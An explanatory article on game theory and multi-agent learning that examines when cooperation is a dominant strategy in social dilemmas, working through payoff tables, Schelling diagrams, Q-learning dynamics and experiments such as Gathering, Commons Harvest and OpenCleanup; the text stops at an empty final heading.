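# When cooperation is a dominant strategy for learning agents in social dilemmas

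## What does it mean for cooperation to be a dominant strategy?

In a social dilemma, each participant can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off if all of them do. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of villagers logging a common forest, where whoever fells an extra tree keeps the profit but the whole village bears the damage. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two countries with trade barriers against each other. Each is better off keeping its own barrier whatever the other does, though both would gain from free trade. The best-known model of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried it out in early 1950 on two colleagues, who played a hundred successive rounds. The name comes from a later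 story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess.

Researchers now study social dilemmas with computer programs that learn. Such a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever has earned it the most. The procedure itself gives it no reason to look after the other participants. Cooperation would be most reliable where it is a dominant strategy, meaning the choice that earns an agent the most whatever the others do. An agent with such a strategy doesn't need to trust its partners or predict their actions. This is a demanding condition, and researchers who report that cooperation benefits an agent have often shown something weaker or different.

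### One game, four cells

The running example is the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose choices label the rows.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
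|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

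All four cells follow from one rule. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit *b* of 3 and gives up 1 point, the cost *c*, that it would have kept by defecting. What a player receives from its partner doesn't depend on its own choice, so defecting earns exactly 1 more in both columns. Predicting the partner's choice doesn't change this. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + 1.

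### Strict and partial dilemmas

Game theorists do not all draw the boundary of "social dilemma" in the same place. The definition of Willis and colleagues has three parts, and each must hold for every agent:

1. The group's total payoff is higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.
2. The agent itself earns more by defecting.
3. The agent prefers the outcome in which everyone cooperates to the one in which everyone defects.

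A dilemma is strict if the second condition holds whatever the others do, and partial if it holds for at least one combination of their choices but not necessarily all. The Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, while Chicken and Stag Hunt are partial.

| Chicken | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
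|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, an agent should defect if the other agent cooperates (earning 4 rather than 3) and cooperate if the other defects (1 rather than 0). In Stag Hunt, the best responses are reversed. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can hunt a hare alone. An agent should therefore cooperate by hunting the stag if its partner does (4 rather than 3), and defect by hunting a hare if its partner defects (1 rather than 0). Leibo and colleagues call the motive for defecting greed in Chicken and fear in Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both motives.

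Whether a game meets the first condition depends on how the group's good is measured. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets it when the measure is the sum of payoffs, but would fail if the measure were the payoff of the worst-off agent, because cooperating with a defector lowers the minimum from 1 to 0.

### Best replies, equilibria and dominance

A best reply is the strategy that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where each is a best reply to the others, so no agent gains by changing strategy alone. If agents choose their actions without randomising, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both agents defect. Stag Hunt has two, since either both hunters stay or both leave. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one agent cooperates while the other defects.

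*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, gives the standard formal definition of dominance. An agent earns *u*(*a*, *x*) from action *a* when the others do *x*. Action *a* strictly dominates action *a′* if *u*(*a*, *x*) > *u*(*a′*, *x*) for every possible *x*. It weakly dominates *a′* if *u*(*a*, *x*) ≥ *u*(*a′*, *x*) for every *x*, with a strict inequality for at least one. A dominant strategy dominates every alternative. If the lone defector's payoff in the running example falls from 4 to 3, defection becomes only weakly dominant, because it ties with cooperation against a cooperator and still earns more against a defector.

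A game can have a single equilibrium even if not every player has a dominant strategy. In one of the games in *CoopEval*, an investor decides whether to trust a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. Keeping the returns is dominant for the partner, who earns more by doing so whether the investor trusts (20 rather than 10) or refuses (4 rather than 2). The investor has no dominant choice, because trusting earns 10 rather than 6 if the partner shares, but 0 rather than 4 if the partner does not. Refusing becomes the better choice only once the investor concludes that the partner will not share. A program that learns only from its own rewards does not reason this way, so it would have to learn to refuse from the low payoffs it gets when it trusts.

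Where neither action is dominant, a common fallback is to ask which does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Game theorists call that choice risk-dominant. In the Stag Hunt above the answer is a tie, since staying averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and leaving averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version in which hare hunters earn 3 whether or not the partner joins them. Leaving then averages 3 against 2 for staying, and it is risk-dominant even though both hunters would be better off with the stag. (That version is a dilemma by the inequalities of Leibo's group, but it fails the first condition of Willis's: an agent that stays while its partner leaves cuts the total from 6 to 3.)

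### What a learning agent does

A learning agent has a policy, which is a rule for picking an action from what it observes, possibly at random. After each action it receives a reward. Many such agents, including those of Leibo and colleagues, use a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow, in the long run, from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After a reward *r* has arrived and the situation has become *s′*, the agent corrects its estimate:

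*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available to the agent in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth relative to the same reward now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it explores by acting at random. Otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action is better. An independent learner uses only its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, which the update rule does not account for.

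For such an agent, the rewards in this formula are the payoffs that determine whether a strategy is dominant. If a designer trains the agent on something other than the game's score, it is playing a different game in this sense.

### Four claims that sound alike

When someone reports that learning agents do best by cooperating, the report may mean any of the following:

1. Cooperation is dominant. It earns the agent most whatever the others do.
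2. Cooperation is a best reply to certain partners.
3. One particular cooperating policy earns more than one particular defecting policy.
4. Training ends in cooperation.

In Stag Hunt, cooperating can be a best reply, but it is not a dominant strategy. Staying in the hunt is the best reply to a partner who stays but a mistake if the partner leaves. An agent that learns to stay has therefore learned about its partners as well as the game.

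Researchers compare fixed policies when a game is too large to write down as a table of actions. In Gathering, one of two games that Leibo and colleagues built, two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. No single move in the game counts as cooperating, so the researchers trained agents where apples were plentiful, which produced peaceful policies, and where they were scarce, which produced aggressive ones. They then matched these policies against each other and recorded the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines dilemmas for any number of agents on the same principle, using one set of policies that counts as cooperating and another that counts as defecting.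 This is a sensible way to simplify a complicated game, but the table covers only the policies that went into it, and Leibo's group point out that the two sets need not contain every policy an agent could adopt. A cooperating policy that earns more than the defecting one against either opponent is dominant in the table, but a policy that nobody trained might beat it.

The outcome of training depends on how the agents learn as well as on the game's payoffs. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each of which adjusts its strategy in the direction that most rapidly improves its own payoff. If all of them learn at the same rate, the population ends in constant defection. If their rates vary, it approaches generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections,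 and the group gets close to the best payoff it could. The game's payoffs are the same in both cases, so dominance cannot explain the difference. Training may also fail to settle. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports that independent Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can fall into oscillations that appear only after millions of steps.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, write that cooperative strategies can be "dominant" in a time-averaged sense, meaning that two learners who never stop exploring spend more time in cooperative strategies than in defecting ones. This has no bearing on whether cooperation is best whatever the partner does.

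Willis and colleagues (2025) first train agents selfishly, then make them share more and more of their rewards, and look for the point at which the selfish policies turn cooperative. Since the agents start far from cooperation, the researchers take this convergence as strong evidence that cooperation has become dominant. It is good evidence that cooperation attracts this kind of learner from an unfavourable start, but it does not establish dominance, even if no other resting point exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "neither", in which mutual defection is still the only equilibrium although defection is no longer dominant. With the payoffs of the running example, an agent facing a partner who picks "neither" earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Learners might well end in mutual defection every time, even though defection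 is not the best reply to "neither". Similarly, learners can always end in mutual cooperation without cooperation being dominant.

Learners can come to cooperate even in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) change the update rule so that an agent revises its estimates only after rounds in which all agents chose the same action. The estimates therefore never include the 4 points for defecting alone, and the agent cooperates because it compares 3 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. Defection is still dominant because the payoffs are unchanged, and *Kant-Q* says that the method is vulnerable to partners who defect.

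This design draws on an old argument about copies. If the partner is an exact replica of the agent, both will act alike, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each, and the agent should cooperate. Opponents reply that the agent's choice does not cause the replica's, and that defecting is better by 1 whatever the replica does. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right. But dominance, by definition, compares actions while holding the partner's action fixed, so the replica argument can show at most that an agent should sometimes choose a dominated action, not that cooperation is dominant.

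### Repetition leaves no dominant strategy

The usual remedy for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat it, so that agents can answer defection with defection. A strategy then specifies a move for every possible history, including a first move made before the agent has seen anything. Axelrod proves, using only two possible partners, that no strategy in this game is best regardless of the partner's strategy if future payoffs carry enough weight.

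The first partner always defects, whatever the agent does. Each time the agent cooperates, it gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing in later rounds. Its only best reply is therefore to defect in every round.

The second partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects for ever. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that 1 point in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Steady cooperation earns 3 × 10 = 30. An agent that defects at once gets 4, and from then on at most 1 per round, which adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 and makes 13. The best reply must open with cooperation. (In this game that holds for any discount factor above one third.)

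A dominant strategy would have to open with defection against one partner and with cooperation against the other. No strategy can do both, and one that opens at random does worse than the best response to each of them. No strategy is even weakly dominant, because a weakly dominant strategy must also never do worse than any alternative. The argument rules out constant defection as well as cooperation, so defection is no longer dominant when players are patient, but no other strategy becomes dominant either.

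Defecting in every round is not a dominant strategy even when the agents know which round is last. Agents who reason backwards from the last round will defect throughout, but only if each is sure that the other reasons in the same way. Suppose an agent plays the running example twice against a partner using tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Cooperating and then defecting earns the agent 3 + 4 = 7, while defecting twice earns 4 + 1 = 5.

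The endless game also shows how misleading a table of two policies can be. Let the cooperating policy be tit for tat, and let the defecting policy be the same except that it opens with defection. With a discount factor of 0.9 the agent's totals are:

| Agent's policy | Partner opens with cooperation | Partner opens with defection |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with cooperation, then copies | 30.0 | 18.9 |
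| Opens with defection, then copies | 21.1 | 10.0 |

Tit for tat earns the most in both columns, so cooperation looks dominant when the partners in this table are the only ones considered. Adding a partner who always defects changes the result, because tit for tat earns 9 against that partner and constant defection earns 10.

### What has to change

By definition, cooperation is never dominant in an unmodified social dilemma. The second condition, even in its softer form, guarantees at least one situation in which defecting earns strictly more, which is enough to rule out even weak dominance. Making cooperation dominant requires changing the payoffs or adding options.

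Changing the payoffs is the more direct way to make cooperation dominant. If each agent in the running example receives 2 extra points for cooperating, then cooperating earns 5 against a cooperator, while defecting earns 4. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. The agents can also make cooperation dominant without outside rewards if they share enough of their own rewards with each other.

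Adding an option to the game does not necessarily make cooperation dominant. If both agents can walk away, and each gets 2 points when either does, defection is no longer dominant because walking away is the best reply to a defector. But cooperation is not dominant either, because defecting against a cooperator still earns 4. To make cooperation dominant, an added option must make an agent's action depend on its partner's, as a binding conditional commitment can. Axelrod deliberately excluded enforceable commitments, exit and changes to the other player's payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because he thought each turns it into a different problem.

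Whether dominance is the right standard is debatable. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only when an outcome with the highest total payoff is dominant, whereas earlier work required only that such an outcome be an equilibrium. By the weaker standard, Stag Hunt needs no resolving, because both players hunting stag is already an equilibrium. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and learners that reach it can get stuck there because neither gains by switching alone. Making cooperation dominant prevents this, but requires larger transfers or stronger institutions.

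Research on language-model agents usually uses the laxer standard. Tewolde and colleagues, whose models all defected in the unmodified games, tested four remedies: repetition, reputation, mediators that act for agents who delegate to them, and contracts that attach payments to actions. They prove that each remedy lets agents reach, in equilibrium, any outcome of the original game that all of them prefer to one of its equilibria. This guarantees only that each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, not that it is dominant. Repetition cannot provide a stronger guarantee because the repeated game has no dominant strategy. A contract could, because it can change the payoffs of a single round.

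## Why does defection often pay more once others cooperate?

A payment for cooperating makes cooperation dominant only if it exceeds the gain from defecting in every situation, and that gain often depends on how many others cooperate. Two agents with two choices each need a payoff table of only four cells to check this, but seven agents need 128. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) used a simpler representation for groups in which everyone faces the same either-or choice and only the number of people choosing each option matters. In the hockey example, players went without helmets because the others did, although one said that nobody would mind a rule requiring them.

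### Three Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram plots an agent's payoff against *x*, the number of other agents who cooperate. One curve, *C*(*x*), shows what the agent earns if it cooperates, and the other, *D*(*x*), shows what it earns if it defects. The agent can choose its own action but cannot change *x*, so it should compare the curves at the same *x*. If one curve is higher at every *x*, the corresponding action is dominant, but if the curves cross, neither action is dominant.

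*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives measured rewards for a version of Stag Hunt in which each of six agents either paddles or flails. When three of the other five paddle, an agent earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so it should paddle in that case.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt have five-agent versions whose curves are straight lines. In the table below, when an agent's four partners all make the same choice, the agent earns what it would earn in the two-agent game against one partner who made that choice.

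| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, agent cooperates | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, agent defects | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Chicken, agent cooperates | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Chicken, agent defects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt, agent cooperates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt, agent defects | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

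In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff lines for cooperating and defecting are parallel, with defection 1 point higher however many others cooperate. Each cooperator loses 1 point and gives its four partners 0.75 points each, 3 in total. More cooperators raise everyone's payoff without changing the advantage of defecting.

In Chicken, the cooperation line starts higher than the defection line but rises more slowly. An agent should cooperate if at most one other does, and defect if three or four do. If two do, the choices give equal payoffs. Many shared jobs have this structure because they need some volunteers but not everyone. An agent benefits from doing the job alone if nobody else will, but if enough others do it, the agent can enjoy the result without the effort.

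In Stag Hunt, the payoff lines cross the other way, so defecting earns more if at most one other agent cooperates, and cooperating earns more if three or four do.

In games like Chicken, defection is the best reply when everyone else cooperates, but it is not dominant. People often loosely call it dominant, perhaps because they picture a lone defector among cooperators. The difference affects where the group ends up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for all five agents to defect, while the Chicken table has equilibria where two or three of the five cooperate.

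### Greed and fear

The two motives for defecting, greed and fear, appear at opposite ends of the diagram. Greed is the motive when defecting earns more while most others cooperate, because the agent gains by exploiting them. Fear is the motive when defecting earns more while few others cooperate, because the defectors would exploit a cooperator. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sorts games by the same two motives and draws a separate pair of curves for each agent when the agents' payoffs differ.

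Fear and greed call for different remedies. In Stag Hunt, where fear is the only motive to defect, an agent that becomes confident its partners will cooperate should cooperate too. In Chicken, where the motive is greed, the same confidence is a reason to defect.

The curves show an agent's best reply only when its two options are compared against the same partners. Comparing cooperators with defectors in one group can mislead. Suppose that two of the five agents in the Chicken table cooperate. Each cooperator has one cooperating partner and earns 1.5, while each defector has two and earns 2. The cooperators earn less than the defectors, yet a cooperator that switched would earn only 1. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines greed and fear by inequalities that compare cooperators and defectors in the same group,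 although its diagrams plot an agent's two options against the same partners.

Schelling also asked how many agents must cooperate before they do better than they would if everyone defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table the answer is three, because three cooperators earn 1.5 each and two earn only 0.75 each, while each agent earns 1 if everyone defects. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, call this number the minimum viable coalition size. A coalition of three isn't stable, because any member that leaves earns 2.5 instead of 1.5. Sometimes no coalition is worth forming if enough others defect. In Schelling's example, whaling ships that limit their catch may gain nothing, however many they are, if enough other ships hunt without restraint.

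The advantage of staying out can also grow or shrink as the coalition grows. In the Chicken table, it rises from −1 to 1. When the advantage grows, a payment that persuades an agent to join a small coalition may be too small to keep it in a large one.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperation in real dilemmas usually takes a series of moves. Leibo and colleagues call a multi-step game a sequential social dilemma if the long-run rewards of its cooperating and defecting policies satisfy the same inequalities as the payoffs of an ordinary social dilemma. In 2017 they trained independent Q-learners in two such games, Gathering and Wolfpack.

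In Gathering, agents earn 1 point per apple and can temporarily remove a rival by hitting it twice with a beam. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The trained agents were more aggressive when apples were scarcer and when rivals were removed for longer.

Agents in Gathering usually had both greed and fear as motives for defecting. They had a greed motive because an agent that removes its rival can take every apple. They had a fear motive because an agent that never fires gets no time alone with the apples when its rival is aggressive. If both agents are aggressive, they take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone.

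In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are that close. Hunting alone counts as defecting. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the rewarded distance was larger. Some met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the rewards formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt game.

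Leibo's group also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Agents with larger networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report that the difference in Gathering held at every level of scarcity. They attribute the results to extra capacity helping with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. Defecting is harder in Gathering because the agent must aim at a moving rival, whereas it can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the rival. Cooperating is harder in Wolfpack because the wolves must coordinate, whereas a lone hunter can ignore its partner. A payoff table does not show how hard each behaviour is to learn. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma table, yet larger networks change the agents' behaviour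 in opposite directions.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, also defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival benefits the agent only later, when it has the apples to itself. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, patience makes cooperation the best reply to a partner that punishes defection.

Learners can also behave as fear would predict when the payoffs give them little reason for fear. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) put two independent learners on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent received a reward of 25 for reaching the stag together, a reward of 2 for reaching a plant, and a penalty of 1 for meeting the stag alone. Hunting therefore has the higher expected reward if the partner hunts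 with a probability above 3/26, or about 12%. Yet in three of eight versions of the grid, the agents learned to go almost entirely for plants.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the three failures to the randomness of the environment, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two versions with two random features did well and one with a single random feature did badly. In all three failures, the stag moved at random instead of towards the nearest agent, though one version with such a stag succeeded. Untrained agents probably reached a randomly moving stag together too rarely to learn that hunting it is rewarded.

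### Who bears the cost of an extra apple

With more than two agents, the size of the group can itself create the incentive to defect. Willis and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Commons Harvest, an environment from Melting Pot, a suite of tests for groups of learning agents. In Commons Harvest, up to seven agents share six patches of apples and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the patch, and none grow back once the last one is eaten. Agents cooperate by holding back so that the patches survive.

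The researchers trained one agent alone and then added others one at a time, with 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage. They ran this procedure five times from different random starting points. Groups of two to four agents kept good outcomes in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the results collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing grew back.

An agent that eats an apple receives the full one-point reward, while all the agents share the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose, for illustration, that eating one apple too early means the group loses 4.5 later apples, which the agents would have shared equally. In a group of four, the eater gives up 4.5/4 = 1.125 points to gain 1, so it does better by waiting. In a group of five, it gives up only 0.9, so it does better by eating, even though the group loses just as much. In the experiment, overharvesting raised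 the agents' rewards at first, but every agent was worse off once they all did it.

Incentives may not fully explain the break between four and five agents. A single agent earned more than any group did in total, which Willis and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of coordinating. That difficulty is likely to grow with group size.

In Clean Up, agents also eat apples for 1 point each, but pollution builds up steadily in a river, slowing the apples' growth and stopping it when pollution reaches 40%. Any agent can clean the river, but doing so takes time away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues call this a public goods dilemma, because an agent must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. Commons Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which an agent gains by depleting something that everyone shares.

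Selfish training did not make Clean Up collapse. In a recorded episode with seven agents, three cleaned the river at the start, left to harvest as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had built up and apples had stopped growing. This resembles Chicken, because an agent benefits from cleaning when there are no apples to eat but does better in the orchard once the river is clean.

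Language models have reasoned in the same way. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five agents play OpenCleanup, a version of Cleanup in which the agents must discover which tools remove which kind of waste. For nearly every model, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

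### The measured curves

Researchers must decide which policies count as cooperating before they can draw a Schelling diagram for a game like this. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) presented early diagrams for learned policies and examined how the incentives changed during learning. Hughes and colleagues changed the game to force the behaviour they wanted. They stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of their Harvest game, and removed some agents' ability to clean in their Cleanup game.

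Later work mostly varied the training. Willis and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards with agents trained to share some of them. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster suite of similar games, took cooperators from groups that shared one reward and defectors from groups with individual rewards. *OpenSocialJax* instead used copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna that were told to care either about the whole group or only about their own score.

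| Game | Measured by | When defecting earns more | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | Willis and colleagues | At every count | Greed and fear |
| Commons Harvest, three layouts | Guo and colleagues, SocialJax | When some others defect | Fear |
| OpenHarvest | Guo and colleagues, OpenSocialJax | At every count | Greed and fear |
| Clean Up | Guo and colleagues, SocialJax | When enough others cooperate | Greed |
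| OpenCleanup | Guo and colleagues, OpenSocialJax | When all others cooperate, but not when all defect | Greed |

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also found that the motive for defecting was greed in Cleanup and fear in a sequential Stag Hunt. But versions of Cleanup differ in how much one agent can achieve alone. In OpenCleanup, a lone cleaner among defectors earns more than it would by defecting, because its cleaning lets some apples grow. In SocialJax, apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean the river, so a lone cleaner gets nothing. Willis and colleagues found that the group's total jumps between one and two cooperators, because pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at the same time.

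In Willis and colleagues' diagram of Commons Harvest, defection is dominant, at least between the two policies they compared, but in the SocialJax diagram an agent does better by cooperating if all the others do. This may be because selfish policies in SocialJax often eat the last apple of a patch, which destroys the defector's own future harvest as well as everyone else's. Whether that loss outweighs the extra apples depends on the layout and on how the other agents respond. The two teams used different layouts and trained their cooperators differently, so neither diagram is enough to establish what kind of dilemma Commons Harvest is in general.

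In another OpenSocialJax experiment, five different language models played together. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow because the others ate them. Both responses fit the curves, in which cleaning can still earn an agent more than not cleaning when few others clean, but leaving apples to regrow never earns more than taking them, however many others do the same. The match is only suggestive, because the curves come from a different model and each uses three random configurations of the game.

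### A game that only looks like a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms, the third environment of Willis and colleagues, has five agents and mushrooms in four colours. Three of them give points, as follows:

| Mushroom | Agent that eats it | Each of the other four | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, so agents can use them as a punishment. Eating a mushroom of any colour makes more of that colour grow.

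If only the immediate points counted, choosing between red and green would be a strict social dilemma. Eating red earns an agent 0.6 more than eating green whatever the others do, although all five would be better off if everyone ate green. Regrowth changes this because an agent that eats a green mushroom gets another 0.4 each time another agent eats one of the new green mushrooms, but gets nothing when others eat red ones. If eating one green mushroom leads the others to eat two more, the first agent earns 1.2 points in total.

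In the Schelling diagram for the mushroom game, agents generally earned more with the cooperative policy, under which they ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others. The group's total was highest when one agent defected, so the game also fails the condition that each extra cooperator must raise the total. Willis and colleagues concluded that it is not a social dilemma under their definition. In SocialJax, however, the mushroom game showed fear, meaning that agents earn more by defecting if some of the others defect.

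Agents that started with all five players present did not discover the advantage of green mushrooms. They ate red ones almost exclusively and earned little. Learning settled on this behavior even though it was not a Nash equilibrium, since each agent would have gained by switching to the cooperative policy. The learning algorithm did not connect eating a green mushroom with its reward, which arrives many steps later through what other agents eat.

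Agents did learn to eat green mushrooms when the researchers added players one at a time. A lone agent receives the full 2 points for a green mushroom and 1 for a red one, so it has an immediate reason to prefer green. With two agents, the eater's share of a green mushroom falls to 1, the same as the reward for a red one. When the fifth agent arrives, the share is only 0.4, but the others are already eating green mushrooms, and the regrowth makes it worthwhile to keep eating them.

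## Do independent learners always end up defecting in a one-shot dilemma?

The mushroom eaters settled on a choice that reduced their own rewards. Learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can make the opposite mistake and settle on cooperating, although each would do better by defecting. This can happen even when they cannot reward or punish each other. Suppose two Q-learners play the running example thousands of times but do not observe or remember earlier rounds. Each can only learn which action to prefer, and defection is still dominant.

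### Two learners, four rounds

Because every round looks the same to these agents, each keeps just two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The Q-learning rule becomes simpler, and it still revises only the estimate for the action taken:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q* − *Q*(*a*) ]

The term γ max *Q* is the same whichever action the agent took, so it favours neither. The example below sets γ to 0, which makes each estimate a forecast of one round's reward. The learning rate α is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway to the latest reward. Both agents start with a slight preference for cooperating, and agent A happens to explore in round 1.

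| Round | Choices | Rewards (A, B) | A's estimates (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.8, 1 | 1.8, 1 |
| 1 | A defects, B cooperates | 4, 0 | 1.8, 2.5 | 0.9, 1 |
| 2 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.75 | 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | A cooperates, B defects | 0, 4 | 0.9, 1.75 | 0.9, 2.5 |
| 4 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 0.9, 1.375 | 0.9, 1.75 |

From round 4 on, both agents defect. Their estimates for defecting fall towards 1 but never below it, while their estimates for cooperating are 0.9. An agent that cooperates alone gets 0, which lowers its estimate for cooperating further. That estimate can rise above the one for defecting only if both agents cooperate in the same round. If each agent picks at random in 10% of rounds, it takes its less-preferred action in 5% of them. Both do so together in only 0.25% of rounds, and exactly one does in 9.5%.

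### Spontaneous coupling

But independent learners do not always end up defecting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) simulated two Q-learners who each decide whether to put 2 dollars into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with benefit *g* and cost 2 − *g*. With *g* at 1.5, doubling the payoffs and subtracting 3 gives the running example. The agents explored in 10% of rounds and had a learning rate of 0.05.

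They settled on mutual defection only when *g* was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of joint defection. The spells look like punishment, but agents without memory cannot punish. Banchio and Mantegazza explain the cycle as follows, here with the payoffs of the running example:

1. While both agents prefer cooperating, each occasionally defects by chance and gets 4. Its estimate for defecting climbs.
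2. Eventually one agent's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it begins to defect. Its partner now gets 0 for cooperating and soon defects too.
3. Both get 1 per round, and their estimates for defecting fall fast because they revise them almost every round. They hardly ever cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating go stale and stay close to what joint cooperation used to pay.
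4. Defecting soon looks worse than cooperating, and both agents switch back at nearly the same time. Neither has cooperated with a defector for long enough to learn how badly that pays.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates err in the same direction at the same time because each agent's rewards depend on both agents' actions. The learners in the table escaped the cycle because their learning rate was ten times as high. A single bad round halved B's estimate for cooperating, whereas a rate of 0.05 would have cut it by a twentieth.

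The formulas in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can be used to calculate what the agents experience. In the running example with 10% exploration, an agent caught in the cycle cooperates in about 92% of rounds. Its partner cooperates in 94.9% of the rounds where the agent cooperates, but in only 61.5% of the rounds where the agent defects. Cooperating therefore earns 0.949 × 3 ≈ 2.85 on average, and defecting earns 0.615 × 3 + 1 ≈ 2.85. The two actions look equally good to the agent, although defecting would have earned it 1 point more in every round where it cooperated.

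The *Kant-Q* method, which learns only from rounds with matching choices, produces a similar distortion on purpose.

### How much exploration breaks the cycle

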